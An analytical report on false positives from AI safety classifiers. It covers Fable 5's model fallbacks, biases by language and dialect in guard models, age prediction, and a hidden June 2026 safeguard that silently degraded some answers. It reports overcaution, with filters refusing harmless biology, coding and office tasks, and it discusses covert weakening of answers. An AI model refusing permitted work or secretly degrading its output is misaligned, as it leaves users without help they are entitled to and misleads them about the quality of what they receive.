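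The classifier blocked four more school biology questions than virology questions, out of 15 in each group. The testers emphasized this difference, but it could easily be chance. Their broader conclusion, that the classifier did not distinguish coursework from research, is better supported and matches Anthropic's description of the launch settings.

The absence of blocks in computer security should also be interpreted cautiously. Exam questions test what a student knows about security, while Anthropic built its cybersecurity classifier to stop people from carrying out attacks. The test didn't include harmless practical requests, such as a programmer asking Fable 5 to debug a login page.

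When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, users also complained that its safeguards flagged harmless requests, and NDTV Profit (2026) collected screenshots they had posted on X. One user, a doctor, had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Others had asked about mitochondria or how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The user who asked about mitochondria did get a basic answer, with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message, so the outlet's phrase "refusing to answer" was not always accurate.

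These anecdotes can't show how often harmless requests were blocked, because people post screenshots of a model refusing a question about caterpillars but not of the thousands of questions it answers. They do show that the blocks extended to topics far from anything that would worry a weapons expert.

### The August retraining

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in its own apps and on its developer platform on 6 August, with the cloud providers to follow. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then generated new training data from the constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught what it should.

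In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Anthropic expected the largest change in everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms, and expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks.

It is not entirely clear what the 85% measures. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, it wrote that the new safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two statements agree only if such requests accounted for nearly all biology fallbacks before the change, which is possible given how broad the launch filter was. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) then reported 85% fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions", which might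 lead a research biologist to expect a much larger improvement than Anthropic had promised.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many blocks remain. As a rough illustration, if the launch classifier stopped nearly every school biology question and the reduction applied evenly, about one in seven would still trigger a fallback. The real figure for simple questions could be much lower, because Anthropic wrote the new rules to let them through. Running the same 120 exam questions again would be an easy way to find out.

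The retraining did little for professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It wants to give those users vetted access, which means it does not expect a better classifier to solve their problem soon.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the new classifier's recall, the share of targeted content it catches. It said that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% reduction is impressive only if recall held up. There is some reason to think it did, because Anthropic used more detailed rules and new training data, which can make a classifier more accurate.

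### Fewer blocks in later versions

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the classifier that Anthropic added in June to close a reported bypass flagged more harmless coding and debugging. This did not improve until Fable 5.1 in September, when Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5.

Part of that gain came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, though penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits still trigger a fallback. Anthropic presented the whole 60% as a reduction in false positives, even though, by its own narrower definition, blocking a vulnerability search was correct while such searches were restricted. The distinction hardly matters to a user who defends software, but it means the 60% doesn't measure only how much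 more accurate the classifier has become.

Blocks fell again with the next version, Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat app, Claude Code and its office-work tool, Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

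If cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all the remaining blocks, these figures, including the overall fall of 55%, suggest that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The estimate is rough because all three percentages are rounded. It fits Anthropic's statement in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that, as of September, false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models. Biology blocks drew most of the ridicule in the summer, but by autumn the filter was probably blocking programmers and security staff more often than people asking about biology.

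Biology fallbacks fell by 85% and then by 40%, which together would leave about 9% of the original number. Cybersecurity interventions fell by 60% twice, which would leave 16%. These are only rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the steps on different products and counted different things. They do support the company's June forecast that it could reduce wrong blocks after launch, but Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

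### What a fallback costs the user

Anthropic has responded to complaints about false positives by saying that most of them do users little harm. It wrote at launch that a response from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This is surely right for simple questions. Opus 4.8 answered every exam question that Fable 5's classifiers stopped, and a student asking about giraffes doesn't need the most capable model available.

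When a filter wrongly sends a request to a fallback model, the user loses more if the task is harder or the gap between the two models is wider. That gap can change quickly, as Anthropic's September results for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, show. Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5, by then the fallback for biology, scored 29.0%. The standard error was around four points, so the two are about equal, and a biologist whom the filter sent from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may have lost nothing. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test, so being sent from it to Opus 5 means losing nearly half of the performance on the kind of work that the biology classifier still restricts.

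After a single wrong flag, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, according to Anthropic's help page. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. The user can switch back by hand, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Editing the message often helps, though presumably less when the trigger was something the user did not type, since the classifiers also read files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services.

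Developers who have not set up a fallback get no answer when a prompt is flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected people testing Fable 5. Most of them used the developer interface, which has no fallback by default. Claude Code was supposed to pass flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 automatically. The anonymous exam testers used Claude Code but got an error message instead, perhaps because they ran it from a script. They warned that when several agents work together, one such error can halt the whole job.

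In some of Anthropic's own tests, models scored zero on any task where their safeguards intervened. This happened to Fable 5 on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The safeguards therefore intervened in at least some ordinary office work, where few people would expect a filter against weapons and hacking to act.

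Blocks can also carry a small financial cost. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage. If the conversation then moves to Opus, the user pays separately for the Opus answer, less a credit for having the new model read the conversation again.

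Some customers evidently found fallbacks burdensome. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. Perla is not a neutral source, because his company directs requests to different AI models and gains when customers spread their work around. But Axios also described the interventions as a major complaint among developers, who are the users most likely to be refused outright or to lose a long task because of one flag.

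## Which users bear the errors

A low overall rate of wrong blocks can hide a very high rate for a few people. Suppose that 10,000 people each send 100 harmless requests. The classifier flags 20% of the requests from 100 of these people and none from anyone else. That makes 2,000 wrong flags in a million requests, an overall rate of 0.2%. If each request is independent, someone in the small group who sends ten requests has about an 89% chance of at least one wrong flag.

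If the classifier also flags 0.05% of everyone else's requests, the overall rate rises to about 0.25%. The operator could remove all of those extra flags and truthfully announce that false positives had fallen by a fifth, but the 100 people who had most of the false positives would notice no difference.

In practice, classifier errors cluster by subject. The exam questions that Fable 5 blocked at launch were all in the life sciences and chemistry. Errors can also cluster by the language or dialect people write in, the groups they mention and the work they do.

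### Languages

Most public evidence on language concerns guard models, which are language models trained to work as safety classifiers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages: three guard models, an older toxicity classifier and a list of offensive words. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. Some were hateful but contained no slur, swear word or open insult, and others were harmless but looked hateful, such as one that quotes a racist remark to condemn it.

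The table gives the results of the two larger guard models in five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
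| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The harmless sentences are deliberately hard, so these models would flag far less of an ordinary conversation. The differences between languages are more informative. Both models' false positive rates varied between languages no more than chance would produce, but their miss rates varied widely. If an operator published only false positive rates, Hindi speakers would seem to get the best treatment, when the models actually miss much of the hate written in Hindi.

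To tell whether errors came from poor understanding or a badly set threshold, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often a system gives a hateful sentence a higher danger score than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over nine languages, the small version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.65 and both larger models scored 0.81. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger models scored only 0.59 and 0.54, hardly better than the small one. The more capable models therefore helped most users but widened the gap between them and the rest. Native speakers who labelled the same Arabic sentences scored 0.86, so it was possible to judge them much more accurately than the models did.

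Any ranking of languages calls for some caution. If a classifier had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and testers tried 100 sentences in each, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. The gaps in missed hate are much larger than chance can explain. But all three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells detection based on behaviour rather than vocabulary, and they tested the guard models on hate speech, a task these models were not built for.

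Wrong flags were less evenly spread in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which tested a multilingual classifier that reads a model's answers. The test used 1,709 conversations, each available in 17 languages. The classifier wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless answers in English, 10.0% in Thai and 12.8% in Hindi. It missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. Hindi speakers therefore got more wrong blocks and less protection than English speakers. The developers ran the test themselves and had built part of the training data from earlier failures on it, so the true error rates are probably higher.

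The drop can be even steeper in African languages. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with difficult questions written by doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in Africa. They generated conversations in which an AI assistant either followed or broke a written policy, then translated the conversations and policies into ten languages. The guard model had to detect violations. Its F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

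| Guard model | English | African languages, policy in English | African languages, policy translated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

PolyGuard is the exception, only because it did poorly everywhere. The largest model lost the most when the policy was translated, which suggests that an operator using that model should leave its rules in English. An F1 score can't show whether users would suffer more from wrong blocks or missed violations. The translations came from Google Translate, so some of the loss may be due to clumsy text, although the researchers discarded the poor translations.

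The language of a user's instruction can also change a guard's verdict on an agent's action, even when the action stays the same. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 1,220 steps from recorded agent tasks, translated the user's instruction but not the tool calls, and tested whether 19 guards classified each step as safe. Three leading commercial models shifted by about one percentage point at most. The effect was larger among smaller open models and differed between them. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, wrongly blocked 5.0 percentage points more harmless steps when the instruction was in Amharic, while the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano caught 7.4 points fewer attacks.

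A few cases are also much worse than these averages. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps for one instruction, and 92% after the instruction was translated into Turkish. A user who typed the Turkish version would find the agent practically useless. The best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, seems to have stayed steady because it ignored the user's instruction, which was the part that changed. It gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the instruction altogether.

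Many languages have no safety test set, so nobody can say how large the problem is for their speakers. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes its 2,951 prompts as the first public safety test set for Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers, but it covers only the standard written language and leaves out the two main dialects. Translating an English test is a poor substitute, partly because the rules differ from place to place. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the test questions in *BabelSafe* directly in 13 language settings, based on the AI regulations that apply in each.

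None of these tests covers the filters against weapons and hacking that Anthropic puts in front of its models. Sharma and colleagues translated some of the training prompts for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which should help in the languages they chose, but the filters are probably less accurate in some of the others.

### Dialects and mentions of identity

Researchers were measuring unequal errors in toxicity detection by 2018. The best-documented dialect bias is against African American English, and Sabadin and colleagues summarise the main findings, which date from 2019. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The classifiers had learned this bias from the human labels in their training data. Annotators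 labelled fewer of the tweets in African American English as offensive when the team told them which dialect a tweet was probably written in. In the same year, Thomas Davidson and two co-authors trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

A recent test of filters for image generators suggests that the problem largely persists in a different form. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 4,616 standard American English prompts in five other varieties of English, then compared how filters treated the versions. The table shows two of the filters, NSFW-T (a small open classifier) and OpenAI's Moderation service.

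| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI Moderation: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T assigned a danger score of 0.07 to a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it when the description was in standard English, and 0.69 when it was in African American English. OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any variety (about 0.2%), but it caught somewhat fewer harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard English. Dialect speakers may therefore get too much filtering in one product and too little in another, and an overall accuracy figure would not show either problem.

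Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to be the cause. When Kim and colleagues added random typing errors that changed the text about as much as the dialect did, NSFW-T flagged almost no extra harmless prompts. Training data explains more. A classifier trained only on standard English showed an average gap of about 11 points between harmless prompts in dialect and those in standard English, but the gap almost disappeared once 1% of the training examples were in dialect. This fix may be less effective in practice, because a language model wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, no native speakers checked it, and real speech varies much more.

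Words that name a group can also set off a filter. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it, and 52% of English sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for themselves or their friends. People who are often the target of abuse have more reason than most to write such sentences.

The models behind the filters show a similar bias. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. These refusals come from the model's own training, which may also contain a bias against dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English.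 An operator that removes a bias from its classifier may therefore still find the same bias in the model.

### People whose work resembles misuse

People in some professions use words associated with harm every day. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, a security engineer who needs to know how an exploit works to patch it, and a historian of chemical attacks in the First World War. A good answer to any of them shares most of its words with a dangerous one, but the dangerous one gives usable instructions for causing harm.

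The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 was supposed to assess answers, but it had learned to rely mostly on the question. In a test on 332 pairs of answers, each containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same question, it flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. In the rest, it flagged both or neither. A filter like this would block a careful clinical answer because a nurse's question sounded alarming.

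Such errors are hard to fix without letting real harm through. In one experiment the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and retrained the classifier. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the classifier had learned to label whole topics as safe. Training on matched pairs, each made up of a safe answer and a harmful one with similar wording, worked better. False positives then fell by 38% across six English tests, and the classifier also missed less harm. It still flagged 14.3% of the harmless answers in those tests, many of which are deliberately borderline.

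Fable 5's classifiers affect some professions much more than others. The August retraining probably helped clinicians most and research biologists least, since topics such as virology stayed off limits. A family doctor may ask about a virus once a month and lose a few minutes to a block, but a virologist asks about little else, so the same rule makes the model nearly useless for that work. Among security staff, those who mostly look for bugs are less affected than penetration testers, whose main work still triggered a fallback on Fable 5.1.

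To test a safeguard, safety researchers have to write the prompts it is meant to stop, which the classifier detects as an attack. Researchers who study how language models are built may also run into Anthropic's separate restrictions on developing frontier models. An employee of a large laboratory can ask for an exemption, but a graduate student doing the same work from a personal account may just be flagged repeatedly.

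### Verified access

Operators can reduce wrong blocks for professionals by checking who they are in advance and relaxing some filters for them, as supporters of restricted access recommend. The main developers have begun to do this, though they started with different groups. Anthropic began by giving Mythos 5 to defenders of critical software, and it offers biologists a similar route through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders accepts independent security professionals as well as approved companies.

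Any such verification scheme has to check something, such as an employer, a licence or a publication record, so it suits people in established institutions. A hobbyist who reports software bugs, a student between degrees or a biologist at a small company in a country the provider knows little about may have equally good reasons to ask but much less evidence of them. Users who would rather not hand over identity documents are also left with the general filter. These people often have the least power to complain, so a provider that has satisfied its verified customers may feel less pressure to improve the general filter.

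Verifying users' credentials also does not reduce errors unrelated to their profession, such as those a classifier makes on Hindi or African American English. Reducing those errors requires better training and testing.

### People in distress

Self-harm filters differ from weapons filters because the person at risk is usually the user, so a block may be the worst possible response. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that, whichever model the user had chosen, it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through its answer. The aim is to give these users a more careful model, unlike Fable 5's fallback, which sends people to a weaker one.

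In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to more than a million people a week. It warned that the estimate could change considerably as its methods improve, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

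With such a low base rate, even a good detector will often be wrong about the users it flags. If it recognised 95% of these people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, about seven out of eight flagged users would not be in danger. They might be novelists, nurses or people grieving for a friend. A slower and more careful answer would do most of them little harm, though some would resent the change of model or find the tone patronising. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if a flag led to a call to the police.

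OpenAI had clinicians compare answers about suicide and self-harm, and they found 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians' agreement with each other about what counts as a good answer was between 71% and 77%. This is some evidence for moving distressed users from the older model to the newer one. But the clinicians rated only the text, so their ratings don't show whether users were safer afterwards. To show that, OpenAI would have to follow what happens to users, which raises problems of privacy and consent.

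### Minors, and adults taken for minors

Age prediction classifies the account instead of a single message. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about. The system can override a stated date of birth, and a later prediction can move someone out of the adult version even after long use.

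An account that the system judges to be a minor's stays open but gets extra restrictions on graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Parents who have linked their account can set quiet hours and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI also applies the restricted version by default when it lacks confidence or information about someone's age. This is a safety margin like the one around biology, but here it restricts adults with unusual habits or new accounts.

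OpenAI's two descriptions of the system give no error rate for either adults or teenagers. The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". A hypothetical example shows why the rate matters. If 10 of every 100 users are minors and the system is right about 90% of people in each age group, it will put nine minors and nine adults in teen mode and give one minor the adult version. Half of the users in teen mode would be adults.

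TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported early complaints that more than a few adult subscribers had been put in teen mode. It suggested that late-night use or an interest in topics popular with teenagers might be enough to trigger the switch, even for long-time subscribers. Such reports show that the error happens but not how often, and teenagers wrongly given the adult version have little reason to complain.

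An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the error by proving their age to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an age estimate with OpenAI. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

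Some users found this remedy worse than the mistake. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription rather than send a selfie. In January OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but its later help page says verification is not available for every account. Adults reclassified by an updated prediction can verify at any time, while others have to check whether they have the option. An adult who has no identity papers and doesn't want to be photographed must in practice accept the restrictions or leave.

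## What users are told when a filter acts

An operator that flags a request can refuse it and give a reason, refuse it without one, pass it to another model and announce the change, or make the answer worse without telling the user.

| Treatment | What the user learns | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | That a filter acted, and on which topic | Remove whatever set it off, try another model or report a mistake |
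| Unexplained refusal | Only that no answer is coming | Guess at the cause and reword, or give up |
| Announced fallback | Which model answered | Accept the answer, or reword and go back to the first model |
| Silent change | Nothing | Nothing, unless the answer is bad enough to arouse suspicion |

Telling users why a filter blocked them helps most when they are unlikely to guess the reason. One of Fable 5's classifiers looks for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which is valuable to distillers. According to Anthropic, an ordinary program can trigger it by telling the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering. A developer who sees the category of the block can delete that instruction, rather than spend what might be an afternoon rewording a question that didn't cause the block.

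Some of Fable 5's refusals still come without an explanation. If a block doesn't match one of Anthropic's named categories, the developer receives neither a category nor a description.

### Chats, programs and long tasks

For someone chatting with Fable 5, a fallback to another model is mostly a nuisance. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how to turn switching off. With switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or picks a weaker model. A silent change is less annoying at the time but may do more harm, because the user could act on a poor answer, believing it was the model's best.

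A program can easily miss a block because a refusal reaches it as a successful response. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring which only counts errors will miss refusals. A program can also miss a fallback to a weaker model. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it and marks the point where one model took over from the other. But if the conversation stays on the weaker model, later responses lack that marker, because no model declined those turns. The program therefore has to check the model's name every time. Even when Anthropic reports the switch to the developer, the developer's customers learn about it only if the developer tells them.

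A block is more disruptive when an agent is halfway through a long task, because a refusal leaves the work unfinished. A fallback lets the agent continue, but with a weaker model that has less information. When a block interrupts a streamed answer, Anthropic gives the weaker model the text written so far but not the reasoning or tool calls from that answer.

Anthropic measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal occurred and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. If the two did equally well on the other trials, Fable 5 scored about 18 points lower on the trials with a fallback than it would have without one. This estimate is rough because scores vary from run to run.

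A silent change would probably be even worse for an agent, because every later step would build on the weakened one. A user who eventually noticed a problem would have no reason to suspect a filter and would look for a bug in their own code.

### The June 2026 reversal

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made a change for one kind of request without telling the user when it applied. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

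The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried that other developers might build equally dangerous models sooner and without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic listed three methods it might use:

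- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of the model's weights

The original card estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount, the safeguard would weaken the answers to about 30% of their requests. Laboratories that build models probably send much more than the average customer, which would lower the share, but even at ten times the average it would be about 3%.

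Objections began within hours. According to Goldman, they came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its regular critics. Some developers already distrusted the company because earlier in the year it had quietly changed its coding tool in ways they said made the tool worse. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" about chip design to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

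About a day after the launch, Anthropic told Wired and Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Early on 11 June, ClaudeDevs said that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card the same day to describe the visible fallback. The revised card no longer gives the 0.03% estimate, which is one reason later accounts of the episode differ. The restriction on frontier development stayed in force.

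### The case for hiding a safeguard

ClaudeDevs said Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because a visible one takes time to make robust, whereas Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and launch it quickly "with very few false positives".

The argument has some force, because an attacker who sees a block can reword at once, while one who gets a plausible but mediocre answer must first work out whether it is mediocre, which may mean running the code or asking an expert. The operator can then restrict only the requests that worry it, without a wide safety margin around them.

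But the people this safeguard targeted are unusually good at noticing a weakened answer. A laboratory that trains frontier models routinely measures the speed of its software, and it could ask Opus 4.8 the same question and compare the answers. It also had reason to check, because Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the system card. A student or a small research group would be much more likely to trust a weakened answer. Hiding the safeguard may therefore have fooled mainly people Anthropic did not need to stop.

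Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim about false positives. Users report wrong blocks when they see them, but they can't see a hidden safeguard act. Very few would complain even if the classifier were often wrong, so the operator has to find the mistakes by reviewing its own traffic.

Deliberately weakening a model can also have side effects. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which looked like signs of distress. The company tracked such signs during development and found no increase in the version it launched. That result is reassuring, but the early failures suggest that lowering a model's performance on one topic is more prone to side effects than sending the request elsewhere.

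### The case against it

Critics objected first to the deception. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, pointed out that Anthropic had to either modify the model or alter the user's input, without telling the user. He said a dangerous next step would be a model that silently manipulates a workplace because it classifies the work as unsafe, but that Anthropic had not taken this step. He also thought the few affected users mattered more than their share of traffic suggests, because they include people outside the big laboratories who help the public understand AI.

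Silent weakening can also lead to false research findings. Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 to implement two methods of training a model, and the safeguard weakens the code for one of them. The student may conclude that this method is worse and publish that result. An open refusal would have delayed the student by a day or two but would not have misled them.

Developers who test models for their own products have a similar problem. Several people who replied to ClaudeDevs welcomed the change for this reason. One said silent switches had made it impossible to benchmark their workflows, and another said testers could now sort their results by which model answered.

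The damage to trust may last longer than the safeguard did. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing course quickly but said this did not fully repair the trust it had broken. Users who know that a provider once secretly weakened its answers may suspect it again after any bad answer, on any topic, and the provider can't easily prove them wrong.

ClaudeDevs had warned that making the safeguard visible would bring more false positives for a while, but by September Anthropic counted frontier model development among the categories with low volumes of false positives. The volume may be low because few people ask about the topic, and Anthropic has not published a rate from before the change to compare. Still, if visibility had forced a much broader filter, the volume should have risen noticeably. On this evidence, Anthropic gained a little speed at launch by hiding the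 safeguard and lost a good deal of trust.

### What independent testers could measure

Outside testers had trouble tracking even the fallbacks that Anthropic announced. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

The share of work that the classifiers intercepted varied enormously between tests.

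| Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of economically useful work) | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 100% |

Testers had to decide how to score flagged tasks. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8, so its score measures the two models together. Vals AI published one set of scores with the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals AI index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to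 94th.

The gap on GPQA Diamond also gives a minimum for the share of questions the classifiers blocked. A question adds to the gap only if Fable 5's filter blocked it and Opus 4.8 then got it right. The gap is about 38 points, so the filter must have blocked at least about 38% of the questions, and slightly more if Opus got some of them wrong.

The higher score is close to the performance a biologist gets in the app, while the lower score is what a developer gets without setting up a fallback. Neither score measures how capable the underlying model is.

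On Agents' Last Exam, testers separated the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone, where it passed 22.8%, from those that a safeguard had diverted to Opus 4.8, where the pass rate was 17.6%. It would be easy to read the difference as the cost of the fallback. But the classifiers mostly flagged science tasks, which may have been harder to begin with. A fairer comparison would give the same diverted tasks to Mythos 5, which outside testers could not get. (The overall pass rate of 22.0% is also about a point higher than one would expect if safeguards had diverted 35% of the tasks, so the published figures may not all cover the same set.)

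The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's storage of prompts would have exposed its private questions. Any score for Fable 5 may go out of date without notice, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time and keep the same model name.

Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, now supports the announced fallbacks. Testers can name a fallback model for Fable 5 or leave the refusals in place, and Inspect records the category of each refusal where Anthropic supplies one. It would have nothing to record if a hidden safeguard acted. FrontierSWE, a coding test in Anthropic's system card, includes designing new methods for training models, which is close to the work the hidden safeguard covered. An outside tester who got a poor result on such a task in the first days of the June release could not have told whether the model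 lacked the skill or Anthropic had held it back.

### How users can contest a flag

Anthropic uses reports from its feedback buttons and appeal form to tune the classifiers, but it does not promise to reply or to reconsider the original request. A report may help future users, but the person who files it still has to reword the question, use a weaker model or go without an answer.

ClaudeDevs directed developers to a page for the appeal form, but that page is mostly about more serious measures. Anthropic explains there how to appeal an account ban, how to request a review when it has put an organisation on hold, and where to write about a mistaken warning. It gives no procedure for a single blocked request, and it warns that replies are slower than usual. OpenAI similarly lets users appeal a suspension through a link in the email that announces it.

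Anthropic publishes overturn rates for account bans, not for flags. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the second half of 2025, and its *Platform Security* (2025) for the second half of 2024.

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 1,700 |
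| Overturned, as a share of appeals | About 4.2% | About 3.3% |

These rates don't show that 96% or 97% of the bans were right. Fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. Many of the users who didn't appeal may have run fake accounts not worth defending, but some may have been innocent people who went to a competitor. The figures also cover bans for reasons unrelated to classifiers, such as opening an account from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

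They are an even poorer guide to wrong blocks. Anthropic bans people for repeated violations, among other things, so it usually has more evidence than a single message. A classifier that flags one question about a virus has much less, and reviewers would probably reverse a larger share of its decisions. Anthropic could measure that share by having experts review a random sample of flags, including those that nobody reported, and publish the result.

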